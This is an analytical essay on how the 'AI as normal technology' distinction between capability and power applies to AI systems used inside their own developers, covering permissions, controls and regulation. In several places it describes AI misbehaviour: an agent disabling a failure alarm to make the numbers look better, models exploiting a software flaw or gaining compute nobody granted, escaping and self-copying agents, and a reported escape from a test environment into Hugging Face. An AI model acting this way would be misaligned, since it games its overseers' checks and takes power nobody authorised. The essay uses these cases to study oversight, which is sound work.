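# Capability and power in the "AI as normal technology" view, applied to AI systems used inside their developers

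## The normal-technology view and AI used inside its developer

"AI as normal technology" is a view of how artificial intelligence will affect society and where its dangers lie. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, set it out in an essay of that name, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. They argue that an AI system becomes dangerous through its power (roughly, what it can change in the world) rather than its capability, and that people can control how much power it gets. Most of their examples are systems that hospitals, car companies or the general public have adopted. However, AI companies also use their own systems to write software and run research, often before any customer has seen them. It is less clear how the argument applies to this internal use.

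Narayanan is a professor of computer science and, according to his Princeton page, directs the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor is a doctoral candidate at the same centre and, according to his own page, will join the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor in autumn 2027. They are best known for *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book about exaggerated claims for AI.

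The essay opposes the idea that AI is on its way to becoming something like a separate species, a highly autonomous superintelligence that will far exceed human intelligence and may escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor think this idea has come to dominate discussion of AI. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. It appeared two weeks before the essay, which Narayanan and Kapoor say was a coincidence.

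The essay calls AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. Factories had electric dynamos for nearly forty years before the gains showed up in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades for similar reasons. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they added that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. For instance, few people foresaw how many users would take up chatbots as companions.

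The same guide restates the thesis as a claim that a long chain of causes lies between an improvement in what AI can do and any effect on society, and that the benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Product designers, buyers, professional bodies and regulators act along this chain, and each can slow or stop a bad application. An AI company that uses its own model to work on its own software deals with few of these people. There is no purchase or sales contract, and the first users are engineers who may have helped build the model. The company still suffers if the work is bad. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize this restraint, since they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using.

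In January 2025, three months before the essay, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had taken a different view. Its paper *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a model just before release does nothing about the dangers it poses before then. Crash tests make sense for cars because the main danger is to the customer, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public before it is released. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals nobody intended while it works on the company's own research.

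### From training to use by staff

A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Staff and outside evaluators test the model for both useful and dangerous abilities. At some point during this process, employees start using the model for their work. This is usually called internal deployment, which means making an AI system available for use within the organisation that developed it, though definitions vary in ways that matter legally.

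These steps need not happen in a strict order. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a company doesn't have to keep an internal system stable for customers, so it can keep training the system and connecting it to other tools while people are using it. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request, which are useful for research but which no developer would sell to the public. Some users are AI systems, which may call on other AI systems and assign work to them.

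The period of internal use before release lasted six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). More recent periods seem to be shorter, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). For GPT-5 the known figure is three weeks, which is how long METR had access before the launch, but OpenAI's own staff may have had the model longer. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, about six weeks later.

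Some systems are never released to the public. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a developer's exclusive use of a system can be temporary or permanent. Meta used a system called TestGen-LLM only on its own Instagram and Facebook software. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help, and Anthropic did not want to make that ability widely available. Safe Superintelligence, whose declared first product is a superintelligence, will presumably keep every earlier system to itself.

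A developer can also pause internal use of a model and later resume it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, before any general release, the company gave some staff a model built to work alone for very long periods, paused their access when the model behaved in unwanted ways, and later restored limited access with new safeguards.

### A coding agent's working day

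The following invented case illustrates what a system does during this period. The kinds of access in it come from Kwon and Casper's list of things an internal system can receive and an outside chatbot does not: reading private code, changing experimental code, launching training runs, and working with other AI systems.

An engineer at an AI company finds that training runs on a new cluster of chips stop whenever one machine fails. Each failure wastes about an hour. She gives the problem to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. This agent consists of the company's newest model, still unreleased, and a fairly simple program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results.

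The agent spends the morning reading. It searches the company's code for the part that saves a run's progress, opens the error logs from the last dozen failures, and finds an old design note explaining why the code saves progress so rarely. To open the logs, it needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act under a given account. The engineer's account can open them, so the agent uses her credential.

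By eleven the agent has written a change of about forty lines, which it tries in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Here the sandbox is a copy of the software on a machine with no route to the company's live systems or the internet, so a mistake does no harm. But the sandbox doesn't include the failing cluster, and the change eventually has to be tested on real hardware, so the agent starts a short training run on eight chips. It can do this because the team that runs the cluster has given agents permission to start small runs. A permission is a right explicitly given to a system, such as the right to read a file or change a program. It differs from technical access. In an example from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system may be able to reach a social media site but lack permission for some of what it could do there.

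After lunch, a second AI system reviews the agent's forty lines of code and finds a small mistake, which the agent corrects. The engineer skims the result and approves it. Every team in the company that trains a model then runs the agent's code.

Before going home, she asks the agent to find out how often a run should save its progress. It plans and starts thirty experiments. At two in the morning, it stops twenty that look unpromising and uses the freed chips for new variants of the other ten. On Wednesday, she reads a one-page summary and picks the setting at the top.

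The invented Tuesday seems realistic, and even modest, beside the evidence now available. In April 2025 Stix and colleagues could find no public evidence of what access internal systems had, and they acknowledged that their own account described only what was plausible. Better evidence came a year later, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and gave it non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. The law firm Akerman, summarising the full report, writes that the strongest agents completed engineering work that would take human experts hours to weeks, with permissions and oversight comparable to an employee's. Each company could withhold its own information from publication or drop out silently, so a less flattering account was probably possible.

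It is also modest compared with the permissions that outsiders would like developers to report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) mentions permissions such as putting code into live products without a human involved, accessing customer data unsupervised, and changing the system's own weights. These are examples of what to ask about, not evidence that any company allows them.

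Least privilege is the security principle that each actor gets only the access its task needs. Things could have gone wrong on the Tuesday because the agent needed to read some logs but got the use of an account that could probably do much more. Narayanan and Kapoor name least privilege among the methods that companies can borrow from ordinary computer security to keep AI under control.

The other is misalignment, which in their usage means an AI system acting against the intent of its developer or user. Suppose the engineer had asked the agent to reduce the failures, and it had switched off the alarm that records them. The log would show fewer failures, but the engineer wanted fewer to happen. This would be misalignment because nobody meant any harm. If an employee told the agent to wreck the cluster, that would be misuse, because the ill intent would be a person's.

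### The power of a system that no customer has used

Narayanan and Kapoor's general reply to worries about misaligned AI is that a system will have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone gives it access to consequential decisions. They argue that a system that takes its instructions too literally will fail in those settings. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because it was told to get them quickly would be switched off and redesigned.

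Inside an AI company, it is hard to tell low-stakes settings from consequential ones. Fixing the code that saves a training run's progress seems like low-stakes work, where a system might earn some trust before customers get it. But the company uses that code to train its next models, so one could equally say that the system skipped the less critical settings and started in a consequential one.

If danger comes from power and not from capability, the danger of an AI system that no customer has ever used depends on what its developer gives it. The developer can let the system alter the software used to build later AI systems, an ability few outside users could give it. In other respects the system may have very little power, since it has no public users, it runs on machines the developer owns, and the developer can turn it off. Three kinds of access are worth examining separately: access to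 code, possession of credentials, and authority over research.

A company that lets an agent edit a program has certainly authorised the edit, but it is harder to say whether it has also authorised everything the edited program will do. Code ought to be the easy case, because the company decides openly which programs the agent may change and can have a person check each change, as the engineer did. But code keeps working after its author has stopped. The forty lines will run next month, under accounts the agent never held and in projects the engineer has not heard of. Stix and colleagues add that AI systems may come to produce code faster than people can review it.

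A credential lets an agent do anything the account behind it can do, whatever the reason it was issued. If an engineer gives an agent her credentials so that it can read logs, and her account can also delete logs, then the agent can delete them too, even though nobody decided that it should. A company's list of what its agents may do can therefore be accurate and still omit much of what they could do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside evaluators within AI companies, includes a check for this gap, in which evaluators would test whether agents can obtain computing power that nobody granted them.

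Research authority involves no key, and quite possibly no written permission. The engineer still has the right to choose the setting, and she does so on Wednesday morning, but by then the agent has dropped twenty experiments and decided what goes into the summary, so she chooses among the options it left her. A record of permissions would not show this, and "granting access" may not be the right description of how the agent gained its influence. This matters more as AI takes over more of the research. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude, the company's model, already plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such work will lead to superintelligence, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the systems themselves. In a note to their September 2025 guide,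 they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI companies achieve recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.

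## What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by capability and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare one species with another, let alone to place humans and AI systems on a single scale. They replace it with two concepts, capability and power. They think AI's effects on the world depend on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment".

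Their main illustration is human history. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that modern humans are in a sense already "superintelligent" compared with those ancestors. If so, a being can gain enormous power without itself changing. An AI model likewise gains power when someone connects it to a bank account and loses that power when someone disconnects it, without any change to its weights.

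Narayanan and Kapoor don't define capability, and they sometimes use the word for what sounds like power, as when they mention humans' "capability to alter the planet and its climate". It is clearer to keep the word for what an AI system can do when someone gives it a task and the means to do it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a similar proposal from philosophers, in which a system has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

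A general ability is also different from the ability to do something at a given moment. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) illustrates this with two claims, "Jian can hit a home run" and "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch". If Jian is an excellent hitter but has no bat today, only the first is true. A good benchmark score is evidence of a general ability, but an AI system's power depends on what it can do in its current situation.

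### From capability to loss of control

A diagram in the essay presents the worry about superintelligence as two causal steps: rising capability gives AI systems more and more power, and this power leads to humans losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, which may surprise readers who take them for sceptics about AI progress. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that neither the disappointment nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to change one's mind about their view.

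If AI systems keep getting more capable, people can try to stop them from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or try to ensure that powerful systems don't act against human interests. Those who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can keep power from an arbitrarily capable system, so they focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think people can keep power from capable systems, and they would not rely on alignment to make a powerful system safe.

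Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's case against alignment concerns misuse. If a fraudster asks a model for a persuasive email, the model can't tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing, because the rest of the scheme (finding a target, using the stolen password) is handled by the fraudster's own program. Access to the user's personal data might help the model distinguish the two, but it would then have more access than it needs, and the data could leak in new ways. Trying to make a model responsible for safety can therefore give it more power.

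This is a good argument about misuse, but it applies less well to misalignment, where no attacker is hiding the context. An agent working inside a company may have access to the relevant code, the logs and the engineer's instructions and still do something she didn't want. Narayanan and Kapoor regard "aligned with human values" as a fuzzy and unrealistic goal. They also discuss deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during testing and harmfully once it has enough power. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they call it "a mere engineering problem", partly because developers can examine the insides of their own systems. These views explain why they would rather not depend on alignment, though they don't show that it must fail.

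In the *AI as Normal Technology* newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and write that control without alignment is possible, needs no scientific breakthrough, and doesn't even seem "particularly hard". The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues against six of their theses in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the thesis that control without alignment is sufficient.

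### Four claims that can come apart

The argument contains at least four claims, and a reader could accept some and reject others. The conceptual claim is that capability is not power. The causal claim is that an AI system needs power to do serious harm. The practical claim is that people can withhold power from a capable system, and the institutional claim is that the organisations that build and use AI will do so.

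Capability and power could be different things even if an AI system could cause serious harm without having power. A model that can only print text has less power than an equally capable model with a bank account, but a fraudster can still use the emails it writes to empty a victim's account. In that case, the power comes from the fraudster. One could defend the claim that an AI system needs power to cause serious harm by counting everything users do with a model's text as part of its power, but then a chatbot with millions of users would be very powerful even if nobody had given it access to anything. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this difficulty by discussing misuse separately and applying their two steps to loss of control. The claim is hard to deny there, because a system has to be able to change things to take control of them.

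Even if harm requires power, people may not be able to withhold it. A system might obtain access by itself, or its users might find that it is useless for their work without dangerous access. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people can keep control because they assume AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. They add that control will be easier still if AI doesn't become superhuman at persuasion. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they give little weight to experiments in which the most a person could lose was a £20 bonus. If they are wrong about persuasion, an AI system could get access by persuading someone to grant it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* advises developers to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users in this way.

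Organisations may also be able to withhold power but not do so. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the American steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, where companies neglected safety because other people bore the cost, until regulation made the companies bear it. They think organisations usually do better now. They found that most of about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. In self-driving cars, Waymo, the cautious company, is ahead. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

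Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples seem to count against their view. Hospitals used a sepsis-detection tool from Epic, a medical software company. It had looked accurate in internal tests, partly because its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. In each case an organisation let a system influence fairly serious matters before anyone had good evidence that it was reliable. People did notice the failures, as Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably reply, but only after the systems were in use.

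In an interview for the Internet Archive, Kapoor said that aviation and nuclear power demand something like 99.999% reliability. Getting a language model to 90% on many tasks is fairly straightforward, he said, but the rest is very hard. He named software engineering as an industry where, "for better or for worse", safety is not much of a bottleneck. Much of the work inside an AI company is software engineering. Kapoor expects other things to slow it down, since someone still has to review the code, test it and find out what users want, although a company in a hurry can review less.

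Narayanan and Kapoor intend the institutional claim as both a forecast and advice. In the newsletter they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems. A company that hands out access carelessly is evidence against the forecast, at least for companies of its kind, but not against the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that regulation should strengthen the incentives to keep people in control, so they don't expect the market to do this alone.

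### Power as a function of capability and environment

In April 2025 Narayanan discussed the essay on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast. He said that power is "a property both of the AI system and the environment" in which people deploy it, and that the environment is something we control. The remark appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025). One can abbreviate it as

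P = f(C, E)

where P is the system's power, C is its capability, and E is its environment, including its tools, its accounts, the people it deals with and the safeguards around it. (The notation is not Narayanan's.) It is probably best to think of P as a set, namely all the changes the system could bring about, because there is no obvious unit in which to measure power.

Extreme cases show why both C and E matter. A highly capable model has no power if nobody runs it. A ten-line script with administrator access can delete a company's customer database, although it can do nothing else.

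Now hold the environment fixed and replace the model with a more capable one. Write C₁ for the old model's capability and C₂ for the new one's. If the new model can do everything the old one could and more, then

f(C₁, E) ⊆ f(C₂, E)

which means that every change the old model could make, the new one could make too, and perhaps others besides. For example, suppose both models have the same command line on the same machine. The old model tries to open a locked folder, gets an error and stops. The new one notices that the machine runs an outdated program with a known flaw, and uses the flaw to open the folder. Nobody gave the new model any access that the old one lacked. So even if all the danger comes from power, capability still matters, and a developer that upgrades a model and changes nothing else may have made the whole system more powerful.

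This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because there may be a limit to how much power capability can add. Let M(E) be everything that the most skilled imaginable actor could change from the system's position. The system's power, f(C, E), can never exceed M(E), however large C becomes. If a system can only switch a traffic light between red and green, M(E) is fairly small, and even a superintelligence in that position could do nothing else. Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy works if people arrange E so that M(E) is tolerable. Capability can then rise indefinitely, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, without a catastrophe.

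The strategy is much less safe if M(E) is already large and the system's power has stayed small only because the current model isn't good enough to exploit its position. Tests of the current model won't reliably show whether M(E) is large, because they measure only what this model can do. Someone also has to examine what a much better model could do in the same environment.

Power is the ability to modify the environment, but it also depends partly on the environment. A system can therefore use its power to gain more, for instance by creating a new account for itself, so M(E) has to include whatever the system could reach through a series of such steps. Narayanan's remark that we control the environment is true as long as the important changes to it go through people.

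### Granted power and effective power

So far "power" has meant effective power, which is everything a system can change, whether or not anyone authorised or foresaw it. Granted power is the part that the system's developer or user has knowingly authorised. That phrase is not in the essay. The nearest wording is "granted access to consequential decisions", in the passage about reliability in less critical settings. That passage describes the order in which organisations hand over responsibility, but it doesn't cover responsibility they hand over without realising it.

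Suppose a company lets an agent edit its staff list to correct phone numbers. The building's door system reads the same list every night to decide whose badge opens the machine room, but the manager who set up the agent doesn't know this. The agent's granted power is to correct phone numbers, and perhaps other details on the list, depending on what the manager intended, but its effective power includes deciding who can enter the machine room.

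A weak agent might lock someone out by accident, for example by deleting an entry it mistook for a duplicate. A more capable agent with the same permissions could do it on purpose if it had read the door system's manual. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people control how much power AI gets is true by definition of granted power, because a person decides what to grant. The claim is reassuring only if it is also true of effective power, which requires someone to know that the agent's permissions let it lock people out.

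Other researchers had separated a system's abilities from its opportunities before the essay appeared. In 2023, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, used "affordances" to mean the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world, such as internet access. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* adds that affordances determine which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express in its current situation.

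Sharkey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of capability. Absolute capabilities are what a system could do given any imaginable affordances, so even a chatbot in offline storage has the absolute capability to chat. Contextual capabilities are what it could do with its current affordances. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with further affordances it is able to obtain. They give the example of a model such as GPT-4, which may be unable to add two six-digit numbers but could find an online calculator if it can browse the web.

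Absolute capability is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor call capability, and reachable capability is close to effective power, since both include access that a system gets for itself. But Sharkey and colleagues are more cautious. They want auditors to examine any proposal to increase a system's affordances, with stricter audits as either affordances or absolute capabilities grow. They would avoid some increases in capability altogether, such as training a system a thousand times larger before anyone understands the smaller ones. They also consider what a system tends to do, as well as what it can do, since a model may be able to write something harmful but almost always refuse. The definition of power leaves out such tendencies. This is reasonable for people who don't want to rely on a system's good behaviour, but it means that two systems with equal power may not be equally dangerous.

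None of these kinds of capability depends on whether anyone authorised the access. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, also from Apollo Research, accounts for authorisation by treating permissions separately from affordances. Its recommendations, like Narayanan and Kapoor's, focus on a system's surroundings. Stix and her co-authors chose this focus because they think researchers don't yet understand capabilities and tendencies well enough. But they are far more pessimistic than Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect economic and strategic pressure to widen AI systems' access until some system has, or could get on its own, enough access to cause a loss of control if it malfunctions. They think developers can limit access today, but doubt that society will keep doing so unless it manages this pressure deliberately. They also suggest treating AI research and development as a possible high-stakes setting,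 alongside the military and critical infrastructure.

### The controls and their exceptions

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls that fall between leaving safety decisions to the model and having a person approve every action. They expect that requiring approval for every action would either lead to approval without real review or lose out to less safe alternatives. Most of the controls they prefer come from older kinds of engineering and work in different ways.

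Least privilege and access controls limit what a system can reach. Audits assess how well a system performs its intended function, either before use or at intervals, and formal verification proves that critical code meets its specification. Monitoring lets a person step in when a running system behaves unexpectedly. A circuit breaker stops the system when a measurement passes a preset limit, and a fail-safe puts it into a safe state if it malfunctions. Redundancy provides a backup for a critical part. Designers can also make actions reversible so people can undo mistakes.

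AI safety research has contributed several more ways to control AI systems. Language models can check whether another system's proposed action is safe. An agent can pass a decision to a human when it is uncertain or the stakes are high, and developers can make its activity easy for people to follow. Simpler, more reliable AI systems can oversee more capable but less reliable ones.

Only some of these controls withhold power in the ordinary sense. Monitoring the agent that edits the staff list gives someone a chance to notice a change in who can enter the machine room, but doesn't prevent the change. Making the edits reversible would let the manager restore a deleted name, but would not undo whatever an intruder did in the machine room that night. A circuit breaker helps only if somebody thought to set a limit on changes to the list. These three controls work best on power that people know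 the system has. Least privilege works better in this example, because an agent that could change only phone numbers could not affect the doors, even though nobody in charge of it knew that the list affected them.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge several reasons why their optimism about accidents might be mistaken. One is that competition might be unusually intense, so that careful companies lose to careless ones. They expect regulators to deal with this sector by sector, as regulators did with food and aviation. Their analysis leaves out military AI.

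A company that is careless about accidents normally loses money and eventually closes, but a very large one could do serious damage first. If its AI agent controls almost every consumer device in the world, one error could destroy an enormous amount of data. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such a concentration of power is a bigger problem than AI accidents, and that this is why they favour decentralisation. Decentralisation seems right as a policy aim, but it offers little protection if the large company already exists.

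Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose building "AI organizations", large groups of AI agents that a developer controls and that work in parallel with ordinary organisations instead of inside them. People might propose this as a safety measure, to keep powerful AI in few hands. Narayanan and Kapoor think such measures could produce "superintelligence in the sense of power" by giving AI more autonomy, organisational ability and access to resources. So they recognise that a developer could increase the power of an AI system it controls.

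Their remaining exception is an agent that "escapes" and copies itself. The company responsible might be small and obscure, so its size doesn't indicate how great the danger is. This case also fits the idea of granted power worst, because nobody authorises an escape. Narayanan and Kapoor classify it as a misalignment risk and defer it to the part of the essay on misalignment, where they discuss over-literal and deceptive systems but don't return to the copying agent.

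Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. They contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty. If misalignment is like the asteroid in this way, then by their own standards, evidence about how real agents behave when they meet the limits of their access should count for a good deal.

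## Whether use inside a developer counts as deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. This is hard to apply to an AI company whose engineers use an unreleased model to write training software, because the company is doing both at once. How the claim applies depends largely on the meaning of "deploy", which Narayanan and Kapoor do not define.

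"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, divides technological progress into four stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by an individual, team or firm to use a technology, and diffusion is the broader social process through which adoption grows. For example, a coding assistant built on a language model is an innovation. A bank adopts the assistant by deciding to let its programmers use it, and the assistant diffuses as other banks do the same and reorganise their work around it.

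An AI company's decision to let its own engineers use a new model fits the definition of adoption, since a single firm or even a team can adopt something. But this adoption comes before innovation is finished, because there is no product yet. It also feeds back into invention, since the engineers use the model to work on its successor. It is hardly diffusion, because only one firm is involved.

In their September 2025 guide in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". They are answering people who cite how quickly AI companies put new abilities into products with hundreds of millions of users, and they reply that people who have access to an ability don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, for example, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

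Inside a developer, by contrast, few people have access to AI systems, but those few use them heavily. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's statement that AI had generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. This would barely affect the results of a survey of AI use across the economy, because it concerns one company. Slow diffusion across the economy is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer already relies on its own systems.

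### Release or use

On a narrow reading, deploying a system means releasing it to outside users. The guide often seems to use the word this way. It describes companies deploying capabilities "to products", and its "deployers" are customers, such as the tractor maker John Deere. An internal system would then still be in development, whatever work it did, and under the claim about deployment, the risk would lie elsewhere. This would be a gap in the theory, since a system that can change a company's training code has some power as soon as it gets access, even before a product launches.

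In the broad sense, deploying a system means putting it to any use that has real effects. The essay mostly uses the word this way. It describes an arms race as competitors, including militaries, deploying increasingly powerful AI without enough oversight, and an army can use a system without releasing it to anyone. Its remarks on accidents also mention a "company or entity deploying AI" and a "relatively inconspicuous deployer", neither of which needs customers.

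The broad reading also fits their reasoning better, which probably matters more than their vocabulary. They think a better method has no effect on society until somebody uses it for something. This applies equally to a developer's staff and a hospital, so their reasoning gives no reason to ignore use by staff.

However, the broad reading weakens the practical advice. The guide concludes that people needn't "fret as much about the speed of capability development" and should focus more on deployment. Suppose a company finishes improving a model on Monday and gives it to its research engineers on Tuesday, with no one outside the company involved in between. The speed of development then determines how soon more capable systems are used in at least one important place, and anyone who wants to watch deployment has to watch the developer's own research department.

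Some of the advice still applies to a model used inside its developer. Knowing what the model can reach is still more useful than knowing its benchmark score, and the company can still withhold access from a very capable model. But one can't leave developers alone and concentrate on hospitals and banks. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite recommend doing so. In the essay, unlike in the guide, they say only that risks arise "primarily" from deployment, and they approve of regulators focusing on use over development, except when it comes to transparency requirements.

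### Systems under test

A model that is still in training or under test is a harder case, because nobody has adopted it, and evaluators may be running it to find out whether anyone should. But evaluators have to give an agent something to act on, such as a command line and some files, to test it. Training can require this too, since developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks with tools and rewarding success. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

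One could stretch the broad reading to count such a test as a deployment. Two lawyers, Arnold and Llerena (2026), do so in passing in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, where they write that OpenAI "deployed systems more capable than anything available to the public". But then nearly every run of a model with tools would be a deployment, and "development" would cover only things like designing a network on paper or training a model that acts on nothing. The claim that risks arise in deployment would be safe from counterexamples because it would exclude so little. If a test isn't a deployment, the break-in is a counterexample to the claim as the guide states it, though not to the essay's more careful version, which includes the word "primarily".

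The essay's discussion of self-driving cars suggests a better way to think about this. Driving in somewhat realistic conditions produced data that improved the cars, which could then drive in more realistic conditions. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, went through a similar loop in hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say the cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

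A test car has no customers, and one could argue about whether anyone has deployed it. That question doesn't have to be settled before asking how fast the car may go and who is crossing the street. The same seems true of an AI agent under test, where the important question is what it can reach. So the claim about power is more basic than the claim about deployment, and where the two conflict, Narayanan and Kapoor would do better to keep the claim about power. The analogy is imperfect because a company testing a car knows that the car is on a public road, whereas OpenAI believed that its models had no route to the internet.

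### Researchers' definitions of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use almost the same words, and add that a tool is in development while people are still building it and becomes internally deployed once it is working, performing tasks and generating value within the company.

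*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, from April 2026, defines internally deployed models as those that carry out "privileged tasks" within an AI company, meaning tasks that materially shape its research, development or operational infrastructure. These include machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. The paper does not require that a model be exclusive to the company, arguing that for most concerns it does not matter whether outsiders can use the same model.

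These definitions classify common cases differently. Suppose a company has released a model to the public, and its engineers also use it to maintain the training software. This is internal deployment under the April 2026 definition, but not under Stix and colleagues' definition, because the model is not exclusive to the company. If an unreleased model is used only to draft the staff newsletter, that is internal deployment under Stix and colleagues' definition but not under the April 2026 one.

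The definition by tasks is better for questions about power. An engineer can give a released model access to the training code as easily as an unreleased one, and the model's power comes from that access. Exclusivity still matters, because outsiders can't examine a model they can't use. The April 2026 paper proposes the separate term "unreleased models" for such models, and notes that it may be especially hard to judge how much damage thieves could do with one.

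None of the definitions clearly settles whether a model under test is deployed. Evaluators belong to the developing organisation, so Stix and colleagues' wording arguably covers a model that only evaluators can use. Kwon and Casper's boundary seems to exclude a model under test, since it isn't doing any work for the company. The list of privileged tasks includes evaluating models, but this refers to a model that helps run an evaluation, not the one being evaluated. By the most recent of the three definitions, then, the hacking test alone would not have made OpenAI's models internally deployed.

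### Where the law draws the line

Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. They found that in most of them, "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some texts, however, rule out this broader reading. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed US federal law, defines deploying as giving access outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper point out that its ban on non-compliant deployment could therefore never apply to a system that stays inside the company.

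The EU AI Act applies to AI systems that a provider "puts into service", which it defines to include supply for the provider's "own use". Kwon and Casper think this covers internal use within the EU. The Act exempts research, testing and development, but only before a system goes on the market or into service. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that a company could claim this exemption for AI that speeds up its commercial model development.

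It is less clear whether the Act covers internal use of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because its duties for them begin when a provider places a model on the market. One of the Act's explanatory recitals says that a provider who builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper infer that the Act reaches most internal uses, since staff normally use a model together with tools and other software. But the same recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and don't affect people's rights. A company's lawyers could probably argue that writing the training code for next year's commercial model isn't essential to providing a product.

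Companies that sign the code of practice supplementing the Act agree to assess risks along the "entire model lifecycle" and to report serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches, even if they never release the model. Incident reports are due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. But detailed reports on what a model can do are due only when the company places it on the market. For models used only internally, according to Kwon and Casper, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

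California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December, define "deploy" narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, and regulate internal use separately. Large developers must publish a safety framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, they must also send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use. In California, the public can't obtain these summaries through a records request, according to a digest of the bill published by CalMatters.

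Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results. Kwon and Casper add that a model may pass from experiment to everyday reliance without a single moment of deployment. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor as well as for regulators. If engineers connect one more tool each week, there may be no single decision to grant access, and so no point at which the system must already have proved itself in less critical settings.

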